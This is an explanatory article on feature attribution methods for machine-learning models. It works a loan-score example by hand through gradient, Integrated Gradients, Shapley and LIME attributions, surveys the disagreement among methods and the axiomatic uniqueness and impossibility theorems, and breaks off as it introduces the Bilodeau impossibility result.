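# Impossibility theorems and unifying frameworks for feature attribution methods

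## What feature attribution methods compute, and why their answers differ

A feature attribution method explains one prediction of a machine-learning model. It takes the model and the input, and returns a feature attribution, which is a vector with one number per input feature (income, savings, or the pixels of an image). Users read each number as how much that feature mattered to the prediction. People use these methods in medicine, finance and law when a model is too complicated to read, as neural networks and large ensembles of decision trees usually are. Researchers have proposed dozens of methods over the past decade or so, and two of them applied to the same prediction often give different numbers, different rankings, or even opposite signs.

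Impossibility theorems prove that certain desirable properties of an attribution cannot all hold at once, or that these properties do not support the conclusions users draw from them. Unifying frameworks show that rival methods are versions of one procedure with different settings. Both are much easier to follow once you know how the methods work.

The model is a function $f$ that maps $n$ numbers $x=(x_1,\dots,x_n)$ to a single number $f(x)$, such as a credit score. Most methods also need a baseline $x'$, a reference input to compare with $x$. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) justifies the baseline by arguing that when people blame something as a cause, they have in mind how things would have gone without it. For an image classifier, the paper suggests an entirely black image. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey,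 2026) lists other common choices: the all-zeros vector, the population average, and a distribution of inputs instead of a single one.

### The methods

The simplest attribution is the **gradient**,

$$\phi_i=\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x),$$

which is the rate at which the prediction changes when feature $i$ alone moves by a tiny amount. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) was an early use of it for images: one backward pass through the network gives the slope of the class score at every pixel, and the slopes together make a map of the picture.

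**Gradient times input** multiplies each feature's value by the gradient with respect to that feature, $\phi_i=x_i\,\partial f/\partial x_i$, and so treats the prediction as a sum of terms, one for each feature. This makes sense for a linear model $f(x)=\sum_i w_ix_i$, because $w_ix_i$ is the part of the total that comes from feature $i$. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) point out in *SmoothGrad* that a feature whose value is zero always gets an attribution of zero. If zero encodes black, the method will never highlight a black ball on a white background, even when the classifier correctly recognises the ball.

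The same paper introduced **SmoothGrad**, which averages the gradient over $m$ copies of the input with random noise added:

$$\phi_i=\frac1m\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x+\varepsilon_k),\qquad \varepsilon_k\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2).$$

Smilkov and colleagues had a practical motive. They found that the slopes of an image network can change sharply between two pictures that look identical to a person, so the slope at any single point is a poor guide.

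**Occlusion** resets one feature to its baseline value, leaves the others alone, and records the drop:

$$\phi_i=f(x)-f(x\text{ with }x_i\text{ replaced by }x_i').$$

Occlusion originally covered parts of an image with grey squares. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) note in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* that removing features one by one misses the joint effects of several features.

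**Integrated Gradients**, the method of Sundararajan and colleagues, averages the gradient along the straight line from baseline to input and multiplies it by the difference between them:

$$\phi_i=(x_i-x_i')\int_0^1\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)\,d\alpha.$$

Averaging the gradient between a baseline and the input can account for a change in score that the gradient at the input does not reflect. For example, suppose a score rises by one point as a single feature $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At $x=2$ the gradient is 0, although the score is one point higher than at the baseline $x'=0$. The average gradient between the baseline and $x=2$ is 1/2, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives the one-point increase.

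The **Shapley value** comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides a joint cost among players. To apply it to a model one needs a value function $v(S)$, the rule that says what the model outputs when only the features in the set $S$ are available. Then

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\not\ni i}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr].$$

If features are added one at a time in a random order, the Shapley value of a feature is the average change in output when it is added. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced the name SHAP for Shapley values with $v(S)$ equal to the model's expected output given the features in $S$, but the name now covers the whole family of Shapley-based methods. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) uses the name Baseline Shapley for a simpler member, which keeps the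 features in $S$ at their actual values and sets all the others to the baseline. The example below uses Baseline Shapley.

Last, **LIME** fits a small linear model to the large one. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, switch features on and off at random, run the model on each altered input $z$, and look for the linear function $g$ of the on/off switches $z'$ that minimises

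$$\sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2+\Omega(g),\qquad \pi_x(z)=e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}.$$

The weight $\pi_x$ makes altered inputs count for less the further they lie from $x$, so it sets the neighbourhood in which the fit has to be good. The penalty $\Omega$ discourages explanations with too many terms. The coefficients of $g$ are the attribution.

### One loan score, several vectors

Suppose a lender scores applicants by

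$$f(x_1,x_2)=x_1\cdot x_2^2,$$

where $x_1$ stands for savings and $x_2$ for payment history, both rescaled so that 0 is the baseline and 1 is the value of the applicant in question. Her input is $x=(1,1)$, the baseline is $x'=(0,0)$, and her score is 1 against a baseline score of 0. There is nothing hidden in this model, so every number can be worked out by hand.

The gradient is $(1,2)$, because the slope in savings is $x_2^2=1$ and the slope in payment history is $2x_1x_2=2$. Gradient times input is also $(1,2)$, because both features equal 1. With enough samples, SmoothGrad gives $(1+\sigma^2,\,2)$, because the average of $(1+\varepsilon)^2$ is $1+\sigma^2$. For $\sigma=0.5$, this is $(1.25,\,2)$.

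Occlusion gives the attribution $(1,1)$. Setting savings to 0 makes the score $0\cdot1^2=0$, a drop of 1. Setting payment history to 0 makes it $1\cdot0^2=0$, also a drop of 1.

*Integrated Gradients.* The points on the line from baseline to input are $(\alpha,\alpha)$, with $\alpha$ going from 0 to 1. The slope in savings there is $\alpha^2$, which integrates to 1/3. The slope in payment history is $2\alpha\cdot\alpha=2\alpha^2$, which integrates to 2/3. The method multiplies each integral by the difference $x_i-x_i'$, which is 1 for both features, so the attribution is $(1/3,\,2/3)$.

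The *Shapley value* averages each feature's contribution over the two orders in which the features can be added. If savings come first, the score stays at 0, since $f(0,0)=f(1,0)=0$, and payment history then raises it to 1. If payment history comes first, the score also stays at 0, since $f(0,1)=0$, and savings then raise it to 1. Each feature contributes 0 in one order and 1 in the other, so the attributions are $(1/2,\,1/2)$.

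Suppose LIME samples each of the four on/off combinations once, uses Euclidean distance with kernel width $\sigma=1$, and fits $g$ with a constant term and no penalty. The least-squares coefficients are then $e/(1+e)\approx0.73$ for both features. They fall towards 1/2 as the kernel widens and rise towards 1 as it narrows, so LIME coefficients mean little unless the kernel width is also reported.

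| Method | Savings, payment history | The question to which this is the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1, 2 | How fast does the score change if one feature moves slightly? |
| SmoothGrad ($\sigma=0.5$) | 1.25, 2 | How fast does it change on average, for inputs scattered around this one? |
| Gradient times input | 1, 2 | What would each term be worth if the model were linear with these slopes? |
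| Occlusion | 1, 1 | How much would the score fall if this feature alone went back to the baseline? |
| Integrated Gradients | 1/3, 2/3 | How does the total rise divide up if both features grow together? |
| Shapley value | 1/2, 1/2 | How does the total rise divide up if the features switch over one at a time, in random order? |
| LIME ($\sigma=1$) | 0.73, 0.73 | Which linear formula in on/off switches fits best, with near combinations counting most? |

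All of these rows are correct. An extra 0.01 of payment history raises the score from 1 to 1.0201, and an extra 0.01 of savings raises it to 1.01, so the gradient correctly shows that payment history has twice the effect at the margin. Occlusion assigns 1 to each feature because removing either one drops the score from 1 to 0. Its entries add up to 2, even though the score is 1, because occlusion doesn't divide the score between the features. The Integrated Gradients and Shapley entries do add up to 1, the difference between the prediction and the prediction at the baseline. This property is called completeness.

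Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value divide the same total differently because they follow different paths from the baseline to the applicant. Sundararajan and Najmi picture these two points as opposite corners of a square. Integrated Gradients follows the diagonal, where both features are always partly present, and the exponent in $x_2^2$ gives payment history twice as much credit as savings at every step. The Shapley value averages the two routes along the edges. On each route, the output doesn't change along the first edge, so the feature that changes last gets all the credit and the exponent has no effect. The methods are still closely related. If each feature's change is split into many small steps and all the steps are shuffled, the Shapley average converges to Integrated Gradients for a smooth function.

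I would be natural to hope that one of the two divisions is the proper one.

 

Sundararajan and colleagues found the same disagreement with $\min(x_1,x_2)$ at the input $(1,3)$ and a zero baseline. Integrated Gradients attributes the whole change to $x_1$, the feature that limits the minimum, while the Shapley value splits it equally between the two features. Although Integrated Gradients was their own method, they called a preference between the results "somewhat subjective".

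The baseline matters as much as the method. Comparing the applicant with someone at $(1/2,1/2)$, whose score is 1/8, leaves 7/8 of a point to divide. Integrated Gradients now gives $(7/24,\,14/24)$, about $(0.29,\,0.58)$, and the Shapley value gives $(5/16,\,9/16)$, about $(0.31,\,0.56)$. The two methods nearly agree, and the Shapley value no longer ties savings with payment history, because that tie came from the zero baseline. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) warns about all-zeros baselines for a related reason, which is that the meaning of zero for a feature can be arbitrary. With the baseline $(0,1)$, someone with the same payment history and no savings, both methods give the full point to savings. Sundararajan and Najmi see a use for this in lending. If the baseline matches a rejected applicant on the features she cannot change, such as her age, the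 explanation credits only features she can change.

Attribution methods can disagree even on a linear model. If the model has weights $w_i$, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and Baseline Shapley all give $w_i(x_i-x_i')$, while the gradient gives $w_i$. These can rank features differently because the first is an amount and the second is a rate. The loan score shows this when the applicant's features are unequal. At $x=(1/4,\,1)$, the gradient is $(1,\,1/2)$, which ranks savings first, while gradient times input is $(1/4,\,1/2)$, which ranks payment history first.

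### How practitioners meet the disagreement

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) named this phenomenon in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. They interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial firms who used attribution methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always ran several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. The interviewees judged disagreement by the top features, their order and their signs, and 24 of the 25 thought that the raw numbers from different methods were not comparable.

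Krishna and colleagues turned these remarks into six measures. Four compute the share of top-$k$ features that two explanations have in common, in the same position, with the same sign, or with both the same position and sign. The other two compare how the explanations order a chosen set of features, using rank correlation and the fraction of pairs in the same order. None of the six compares magnitudes, so the gradient $(1,2)$ and Integrated Gradients $(1/3,\,2/3)$ agree perfectly on the loan score, although they describe different things.

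On real data, the disagreement was large even by this lenient standard. In one test, a neural network was trained on COMPAS, a dataset of 4,937 criminal defendants with seven features each, to predict whether a commercial tool had rated each defendant high or low risk. Of the 15 pairs among the six attribution methods, 10 showed negative rank correlation on multiple defendants. Sampling error probably doesn't explain this, because seven features have only 128 subsets, so the Shapley values were exact, and the other sampling methods ran until more samples made no significant difference. On a news classifier whose features are words, most pairs of methods placed fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words in the same position.

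Which methods agree is more informative than how much they agree overall. On the tabular data, the gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed strongly with Integrated Gradients, but methods from different pairs disagreed strongly. The definitions roughly predict this, since the first two methods report rates and the other two report amounts. Krishna and colleagues lean towards a different explanation, at least for complex models: such models are harder to explain, so each method may produce a differently false explanation. This surely happens sometimes. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that when a model is highly non-linear even close to the input, there may be no faithful linear explanation for LIME to find. But in the loan score example, the methods disagree even though none of their explanations is false, and none of the six measures can distinguish this kind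 of disagreement from the kind caused by false explanations.

In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people, about half of them academics, pairs of explanations for the COMPAS network and asked which they would rely on. Participants based their choice on the theory behind a method or how recently it had appeared in 33% of cases, on a match with their intuition in 32%, and on LIME and SHAP being the usual tools for tabular data in 23%. When explanations disagreed, participants chose KernelSHAP, a sampling version of SHAP, in 66.7% of the pairs that included it, and gradient times input in 7.0% of the pairs that included it. Of the 14 participants who had met disagreement in their own work, seven settled it by a personal rule of thumb and five had no way of settling it. The paper's headline figure of 86% refers to these 12 people out of 14, which is weak evidence for a claim about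 a profession. Still, choosing by intuition is worrying however often it happens, because it favours whichever explanation makes the model look the way the user already expected.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) adds agreement between explainers to the model's training objective, so developers can adjust how much the explainers disagree. This changes the model, but the methods still compute different quantities. Sarpong and Commey, who hold that no attribution method is free of assumptions, instead ask authors to state five choices: the value function, the reference, the path, the distribution of altered inputs, and, for methods that pass a quantity backwards through a network, the rule for what is conserved on the way.

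### Two theoretical responses

Unifying frameworks state such choices mathematically. Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME, Shapley-based methods and several others all describe a prediction as a constant plus one term for each feature that is present. In *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) derived eight methods, including all seven defined above, by approximating the model with a simple one near the input. The methods differ only in what counts as near and in how they measure the error of the approximation. On this view, two methods disagree because they differ in one or both of these choices, and the user's task is to work out which choices suit the question.

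Impossibility theorems address what remains after that choice. Suppose a second lender uses the score

$$h(x_1,x_2)=x_1\cdot x_2\cdot(3-2x_2).$$

The function $h$ equals the first lender's $f$ at all four on/off combinations, so the Shapley value is again $(1/2,\,1/2)$, and occlusion and LIME also give the same vectors as before. Integrated Gradients gives $(5/6,\,1/6)$. All four methods give payment history a positive contribution, which is correct relative to the baseline. But the slope of $h$ in payment history at $(1,1)$ is $3-4=-1$, so an applicant at that point who slightly improves her record lowers her score. Under the first lender, the same improvement raises it. A reader who sees only the vector $(1/2,\,1/2)$ can't tell which lender produced it, and the theorems establish how general this problem is.

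## The properties demanded of an attribution, and what the uniqueness theorems prove

Experiments have not settled which of these vectors a user should prefer. Sundararajan and colleagues could not think of a test that distinguished between a bad attribution method, a bad model, and artefacts of the test's altered inputs. They turned instead to axioms, properties that every acceptable attribution method should have. If only one method satisfies all the axioms, that is the method to use. Two well-known theorems prove uniqueness of this kind, but for different methods.

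### Six properties

Here $\phi_i(f)$ is the attribution of feature $i$ when the model is $f$. Unless another function is given, the test cases use the loan score $f=x_1\cdot x_2^2$, the applicant at $(1,1)$ and the baseline $(0,0)$.

**Completeness** means that the attributions sum to $f(x)-f(x')$, which is 1 for the applicant. Sundararajan and colleagues consider this property most useful when people use the score as an amount, as an insurer does when estimating premiums.

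**Linearity in the model** means that $\phi(af+bg)=a\,\phi(f)+b\,\phi(g)$. If a bank averages the score $f$ with the second lender's score $h=x_1x_2(3-2x_2)$, the attribution for the averaged score must be the average of the two attributions. Integrated Gradients satisfies this, giving $(7/12,\,5/12)$, which is halfway between $(1/3,\,2/3)$ for $f$ and $(5/6,\,1/6)$ for $h$.

For their impossibility theorem, covered in the next section, Bilodeau and colleagues need only a narrower property, **linearity**. If a model is a sum of one-feature functions, $f=\sum_j f_j(x_j)$, linearity requires $\phi_j(f)=\phi_j(f_j)$. Under the score $x_1+x_2^2$, for instance, payment history ($x_2$) must get the same attribution as it would under $x_2^2$ alone.

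**Dummy** means that a feature the model does not use gets zero attribution. If the lender records the applicant's shoe size but leaves it out of the formula, the attribution of shoe size must be 0. Dummy and linearity in the model together imply linearity, because every term $f_k$ with $k\neq j$ contributes zero to feature $j$'s attribution.

**Symmetry** applies to two features when swapping them in the formula never changes the output. If they also have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline, they must get equal attributions. Savings and payment history must therefore get equal attributions under the score $x_1\cdot x_2$.

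**Implementation invariance** means that two programs with the same output on every input get the same attributions, so $x_1+x_1$ and $2x_1$ can't differ. This may sound too obvious to need stating, but some popular methods fail it. DeepLIFT, for example, passes the difference from the baseline score backwards through a network, layer by layer. Sundararajan and colleagues tried it on two small networks built from the function $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)=\max(0,z)$:

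$$\mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)-1-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\bigr)\quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\bigr).$$

The two networks give the same output on every input. At $(3,1)$, with a zero baseline, DeepLIFT gives $(1.5,\,-0.5)$ for the first network and $(2,\,-1)$ for the second, while Integrated Gradients gives $(1.5,\,-0.5)$ for both.

| Method | Completeness (sum for the loan score) | Linearity in the model | Linearity | Dummy | Symmetry | Implementation invariance |
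|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | no (3) | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| SmoothGrad | no (3.25) | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Gradient times input | no (3) | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Occlusion | no (2) | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Integrated Gradients | yes (1) | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Baseline Shapley | yes (1) | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| LIME | no (1.46) | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

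The LIME row holds for the version worked out earlier, which uses every on/off combination, Euclidean distance and no penalty. A penalty that keeps only a few terms breaks both kinds of linearity, because a feature that would be kept on its own can be dropped in favor of others. The SmoothGrad row assumes enough samples for the noise to average out.

Only completeness separates the seven methods. The other five properties are so weak that a rate of change and a share of the total both satisfy them, which suggests that a uniqueness theorem needs some further assumption.

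### The Shapley theorem

The Shapley theorem concerns a value function $v$, which assigns a number to every set of features. The Shapley value is the only rule for dividing $v(\text{all features})-v(\text{none})$ that satisfies completeness, symmetry, dummy and additivity. Additivity means that the attributions for $v+w$ are the sums of those for $v$ and for $w$. In this theorem the axioms are stated in terms of $v$. A dummy is a feature that adds nothing to the value of any set, and two features are symmetric if they add the same amount to every set that contains neither.

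The proof uses the fact that any value function is a constant plus a sum of simple pieces, one for each group of features. The piece for group $T$ adds a fixed amount $c_T$ when all of $T$ is present. Within one piece, dummy gives zero to every feature outside $T$, symmetry makes the shares inside $T$ equal, and completeness sets each share to $c_T/|T|$. By additivity, a feature's attribution is the sum of its shares across the pieces, so it is uniquely determined.

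The same steps explain the 7/8-point difference between the loan applicant and the baseline $(1/2,\,1/2)$. Switching savings alone to the applicant's value adds 1/8, switching payment history alone adds 3/8, and the remaining 3/8 appears only when both change. Each feature's attribution is the amount it adds alone plus half of the joint amount, which gives $(5/16,\,9/16)$.

All the axioms are needed for uniqueness. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) points out that for each of symmetry, dummy and additivity, there is another way to divide the total that violates only that axiom. For the loan applicant, always adding savings before payment history gives $(0,1)$ and violates only symmetry. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) deliberately gives up symmetry and averages over a restricted set of orders,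 such as those in which causes come before their effects.

### The claim for Integrated Gradients, and its repair

Integrated Gradients belongs to a larger class. A path method follows some curve $\gamma$ from the baseline to the input and credits each feature with the change in output that its own movement produces on the way:

$$\phi_i=\int_0^1\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(\gamma(t))\,\gamma_i'(t)\,dt.$$

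The straight-line path gives Integrated Gradients. Sundararajan and colleagues argued that this method is unique. They first claimed that only path methods satisfy completeness, linearity in the model, dummy and implementation invariance, citing a 2004 theorem on cost sharing by the economist Eric Friedman. They then argued that the straight line is the only path that preserves symmetry.

The score $x_1\cdot x_2$ shows the idea behind the second step. For a path from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$, the share of savings is the area under the path inside the unit square, and the share of payment history is the area above it. If savings stay ahead of payment history throughout, the path lies below the diagonal and savings get less than half, even though the two features are interchangeable. A path that crosses the diagonal could make the two areas equal, so the proof uses a symmetric function that varies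 only along one stretch where the path stays on one side of the diagonal.

Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, showed that the first step is false. Friedman's theorem assumes that costs never fall when somebody demands more and that cost shares are never negative. Neither assumption holds for a neural network, and without them, paths that double back also satisfy the four axioms. For example, a path can go once round the unit square, from $(0,0)$ through $(1,0)$, $(1,1)$ and $(0,1)$ back to $(0,0)$, and then reach $(1,1)$ through $(1,0)$. On the loan score, this path method gives $(-1,\,2)$. The attributions have the correct sum, but the one for savings is negative even though more savings never lower the score.

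Lundstrom and colleagues repaired the claim by adding an axiom, non-decreasing positivity, which requires that no attribution be negative if the output never falls as features move from their baseline values towards the input's. For smooth models, the methods that satisfy this axiom together with completeness, linearity in the model and dummy are exactly the averages of monotone path methods, those whose paths never double back. The main step in the proof is to add a steep enough linear function to the model, so that the sum never decreases and Friedman's theorem applies. Linearity in the model then allows the added function's attributions to be subtracted. The result extends to networks with ReLU and maximum units as long as the paths do not run along the kinks. For $\max(x_1,x_2)$ at $(1,1)$ with a zero baseline, the straight path used by Integrated Gradients lies entirely on a kink, so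 the method is undefined.

The second step also had a gap. Miguel Lerma and Mirtha Lucas pointed out in 2021 that symmetry restricts the path only when the two features have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline. A method could follow the straight line in those cases and a different path in all others, and still satisfy symmetry. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) closed the gap by adding affine scale invariance, which requires attributions to stay the same when a feature's units or zero point change, say from Fahrenheit to Celsius. Every path is then a stretched copy of the path from $(0,\dots,0)$ to $(1,\dots,1)$, where symmetry forces the diagonal. So Integrated Gradients is the only method that follows a single monotone path and satisfies both axioms.

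Another of their characterisations, useful for calculation, is that Integrated Gradients shares the output of a product of powers with a zero baseline in proportion to the exponents. This rule and a continuity condition determine the method for every analytic function. The loan score $x_1x_2^2$ has exponents 1 and 2, so the attributions are $(1/3,\,2/3)$. The second lender's score is $3x_1x_2-2x_1x_2^2$, so its attributions are $3\,(1/2,\,1/2)-2\,(1/3,\,2/3)=(5/6,\,1/6)$. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn consider the Shapley value's equal split of $x_1^{100}x_2$ naive. Their criticism is fair if the exponent should affect the attributions, but a user who only wants to know what happens when a feature is present or absent has no reason to care about the exponent.

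### How two methods can both be unique

The Shapley value averages over edge paths, one for each order of the features. These paths are also monotone, so the Shapley value satisfies every condition in the repaired first step. Only the restriction to a single path excludes it, as Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledged in 2017. They argued for a single path partly on practical grounds, because Integrated Gradients needs 20 to 300 gradient evaluations, whereas the pixels of a 100 by 100 image have 10,000! possible orders.

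The Shapley theorem has a different restriction, because it applies only after someone has chosen $v$. With a zero baseline, the value function of the loan score $x_1x_2^2$ is 1 when both features are present and 0 otherwise. The score $x_1x_2$, in which the two features are interchangeable, has the same value function. The symmetry axiom therefore requires equal attributions for the two features of $x_1x_2^2$, although that formula is not symmetric. The Integrated Gradients theorem applies its symmetry condition to the formula instead, so the condition imposes no constraint here.

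Sundararajan and Najmi listed published methods that all apply the Shapley value to model predictions but choose $v$ differently: some retrain the model without the missing features, some average over the training data, and some substitute a baseline. They concluded that the results differ so much that the uniqueness result is "meaningless". Even when the axioms hold for $v$, the corresponding properties may not hold for the model. With the conditional average as value function, the dummy axiom still holds for $v$, but a feature that the model does not use can receive half of the credit because its value is informative about a feature that the model does use.

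Adding axioms does not settle the choice between Integrated Gradients and Baseline Shapley, because each satisfies some that the other violates. Sundararajan and Najmi list two such properties. Demand monotonicity requires that if raising a feature never lowers the output, raising it should not reduce its attribution. Take $\min(x_1,x_2)$ with a zero baseline, and raise $x_1$ from 1 to 4 while $x_2$ stays at 3. The output rises from 1 to 3, but Integrated Gradients cuts the attribution of $x_1$ from 1 to 0, because $x_2$ is now the smaller of the two. Baseline Shapley raises it from 1/2 to 3/2. Proportionality requires that if the output depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero, attributions should be proportional to the feature values. For $(x_1+x_2)^3$ at $(1,2)$, Integrated Gradients satisfies this with $(9,18)$, but Baseline Shapley gives $(10,17)$. Lundstrom and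 Razaviyayn give four characterisations of one method but still think it unlikely that a single best method exists.

### Do axioms for dividing costs suit explanations?

Proportionality clearly makes sense for investors who put money into a common fund, but much less for features such as savings and payment history. Kumar and colleagues raise this concern about the whole Shapley approach, arguing that the game-theoretic problem it solves may not be the one that people who want explanations need solved.

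Their clearest example concerns who the players are. The parties to a cost-sharing problem are known, but somebody has to decide what counts as a feature in a model. Suppose knowing savings alone or payment history alone leaves the expected score unchanged, and knowing both raises it by one point. Each feature gets 1/2. Now the lender adds an exact copy of the payment history column, and the model may use either one. Under the conditional value function, savings gets 2/3 and the two copies get 1/6 each. Payment history's total share has fallen from 1/2 to 1/3, although every real applicant's score is unchanged. Kumar and colleagues note that if one column is a sensitive feature and the other a perfect stand-in for it, two fairness audits of what is effectively one model would report different numbers.

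They also argue that both main choices of value function cause problems, one because it requires a model of how the features depend on each other, the other because it runs the model being explained on unrealistic inputs. They advise against Shapley explanations except in narrow settings where the numbers have a clear interpretation.

*Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) goes further and calls Shapley values for explanation fundamentally flawed. Any coalition may form in a game, but the paper argues that some sets of features should not count toward importance, because including them can give zero to a relevant feature or credit to an irrelevant one. This objection matters less to users who want to divide a score among features, since they need not accept the paper's logical notion of relevance.

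I think the objection hits some axioms much harder than others.

 

Dummy is justified without any analogy to sharing costs, because a reader who sees credit for an unused feature will draw a false conclusion. Completeness makes sense for a bill, which has to be paid in full, but a prediction doesn't have to be divided among the features. Occlusion's $(1,1)$ is a true and useful answer although it adds up to 2. Completeness is worth having when the user wants to divide an amount.

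### Starting from simple models instead

Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, argue that the usual axioms are too restrictive. They first show how much the axioms fix. Near any point $x_0$, a smooth model is a constant plus a linear function plus a remainder. Completeness and dummy determine the attribution of every one-feature function, and linearity in the model lets one add these up. So every method with the three properties gives

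$$\phi(f)=\nabla f(x_0)\odot(x-x')+\phi(R),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies feature by feature and $R$ is the remainder. The first term is gradient times input, measured from the baseline. If small changes in the model's output also cause only proportionally small changes in the attribution, the size of $\phi(R)$ is at most $\tfrac12 LdM$, where $d$ is the number of features, $M$ is the model's greatest curvature and $L$ is the constant of proportionality. Methods that satisfy the axioms therefore give similar attributions when the model is nearly linear.

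For models with curvature, the result is much weaker than it sounds. At $x_0=(1,1)$, the shared term for the loan score is $(1,2)$. The remainder adds $(-2/3,\,-4/3)$ for Integrated Gradients and $(-1/2,\,-3/2)$ for Baseline Shapley, so it is larger than the final attributions. The bound for Baseline Shapley is about 6.5, although the attributions total only one point. Integrated Gradients doesn't meet the extra condition, because adding $\varepsilon\sin(k(x_1-x_2))$ to the score changes no output by more than $\varepsilon$ but changes the attribution of savings by $k\varepsilon$, which can be arbitrarily large. A direct argument from the curvature still gives a similar bound for Integrated Gradients.

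Taimeskhanov and Garreau keep only the requirement that attributions be linear in the model. They start with simple models, called atoms, that output 1 inside a box and 0 outside. They choose how to attribute each atom, approximate the real model by a sum of atoms, and add up the atoms' attributions. With one natural choice of atom, a feature's attribution is the model's average output when that feature keeps its value and the others range uniformly between 0 and 1. For the loan applicant, this gives attributions of $(1/3,\,1/2)$.

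This construction makes the choices explicit but still requires them. With the same atoms, the unused shoe size would get an attribution of 1/6, the average score over all applicants, which violates the dummy axiom. Other atoms reproduce several existing methods.

### A first incompatible pair

The six properties in the table are compatible, since Integrated Gradients and Baseline Shapley both satisfy all of them. But Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, found a natural property that is incompatible with completeness.

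A network of ReLU units is piecewise linear. Its inputs fall into regions, and within each region the output is $w\cdot x+b$ for fixed weights $w$ and bias $b$. An attribution is **weakly dependent** on the input if it depends only on the $w$ and $b$ of the region containing the input. The gradient has this property because it equals $w$ throughout the region. The motivation is that two applicants scored by the same linear formula should get the same explanation of which features matter.

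If completeness requires the attributions to sum to $f(x)-f(x')$, it conflicts with weak dependence. A weakly dependent attribution is constant inside a region, so its sum is constant too, but $f(x)-f(x')$ changes as $x$ moves within the region unless all the region's weights are zero.

Srinivas and Fleuret prove a broader result, since their version of completeness requires only that some fixed rule, such as summation, recovers the output from the attribution and the input. In a region where the model is linear, it has $n$ weights and one bias, but the attribution has only $n$ entries. If the attribution varies continuously with the weights and bias, two different linear formulas must therefore share the same attribution. (Without continuity, an attribution could encode three numbers in two by interleaving their digits.) A rule that recovered the output would have to return both $w\cdot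 x+b$ and $w'\cdot x+b'$ at every point of the region, which is impossible unless the formulas are identical. A similar argument covers the version with a baseline. One exception to the broader result is a ReLU network without biases, whose output is exactly $\nabla f(x)\cdot x$, so the gradient and the input together recover it.

In their example of the conflict, the score is $x_1+3x_2$ when both features are at most 1, $3x_1+x_2$ when both exceed 1, and 0 otherwise, and the baseline is $(0,0)$.

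| Input | Gradient | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 1.5) | 3, 1 | 2.5, 3.5 |
| (2, 2) | 3, 1 | 4, 4 |
| (4, 4) | 3, 1 | 10, 6 |

All three inputs lie in the region where the first feature has three times the effect of the second. Integrated Gradients ranks the second feature higher for the first input, ties the two features for the second input, and ranks the first feature higher for the third. Srinivas and Fleuret call this counter-intuitive, and it is if one reads the attributions as sensitivities. The attributions are correct as an account of the whole path from the baseline, because the second feature contributed most of the change in output on the stretch below 1, and that stretch makes up a smaller share of the path the further the input lies beyond it.

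Their way out is to credit the biases too. For any ReLU network,

$$f(x)=\nabla_x f\cdot x+\nabla_b f\cdot b,$$

where $b$ now lists the biases of all the units in the network. The full-gradient representation consists of the input gradient and one further term for each bias. It recovers the output exactly, and within a region it stays constant. Take the earlier score that rises by one point and then stays flat, $f(x)=1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$. At $x=2$ the input gets no credit, but the outer bias gets 1, which accounts for the whole output without any baseline.

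The escape works because the result has one number per bias as well as one per feature, so it is no longer a feature attribution. A bias deep inside a network means nothing to a loan applicant. For image networks, Srinivas and Fleuret combine the bias terms into a map over the image, which they call FullGrad. This map has one number per pixel, and they acknowledge that it can't have both properties either.

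They defend FullGrad by experiment instead. On ImageNet photographs, blacking out the pixels that FullGrad ranked lowest changed the network's output less than blacking out the pixels that four rival methods ranked lowest. They had switched to the lowest-ranked pixels because the usual test, which removes the highest-ranked ones, barely distinguished several methods from random removal. In a different test, which deletes pixels to turn a handwritten 8 into a 3, FullGrad did better once they stopped taking absolute values, but the same change made it worse on the main benchmarks. They advise choosing the processing to suit the evaluation that matters for the application.

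## The theorem that complete and linear attributions can do no better than guessing

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that someone who has only a complete and linear attribution to go on cannot, in the worst case, infer how a model behaves near an input any better than by tossing a coin. In the opening example, the applicant's Shapley value was $(1/2,\,1/2)$ with both lenders, although a slightly better payment history raised her score with one and lowered it with the other. Integrated Gradients returned different vectors for the two lenders, but it is also complete and linear, so the theorem applies to it too.

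The proof is short and needs only one-feature models. The set-up needs the most care, because the result is easy to misquote unless one specifies what the user is asking and what counts as guessing.

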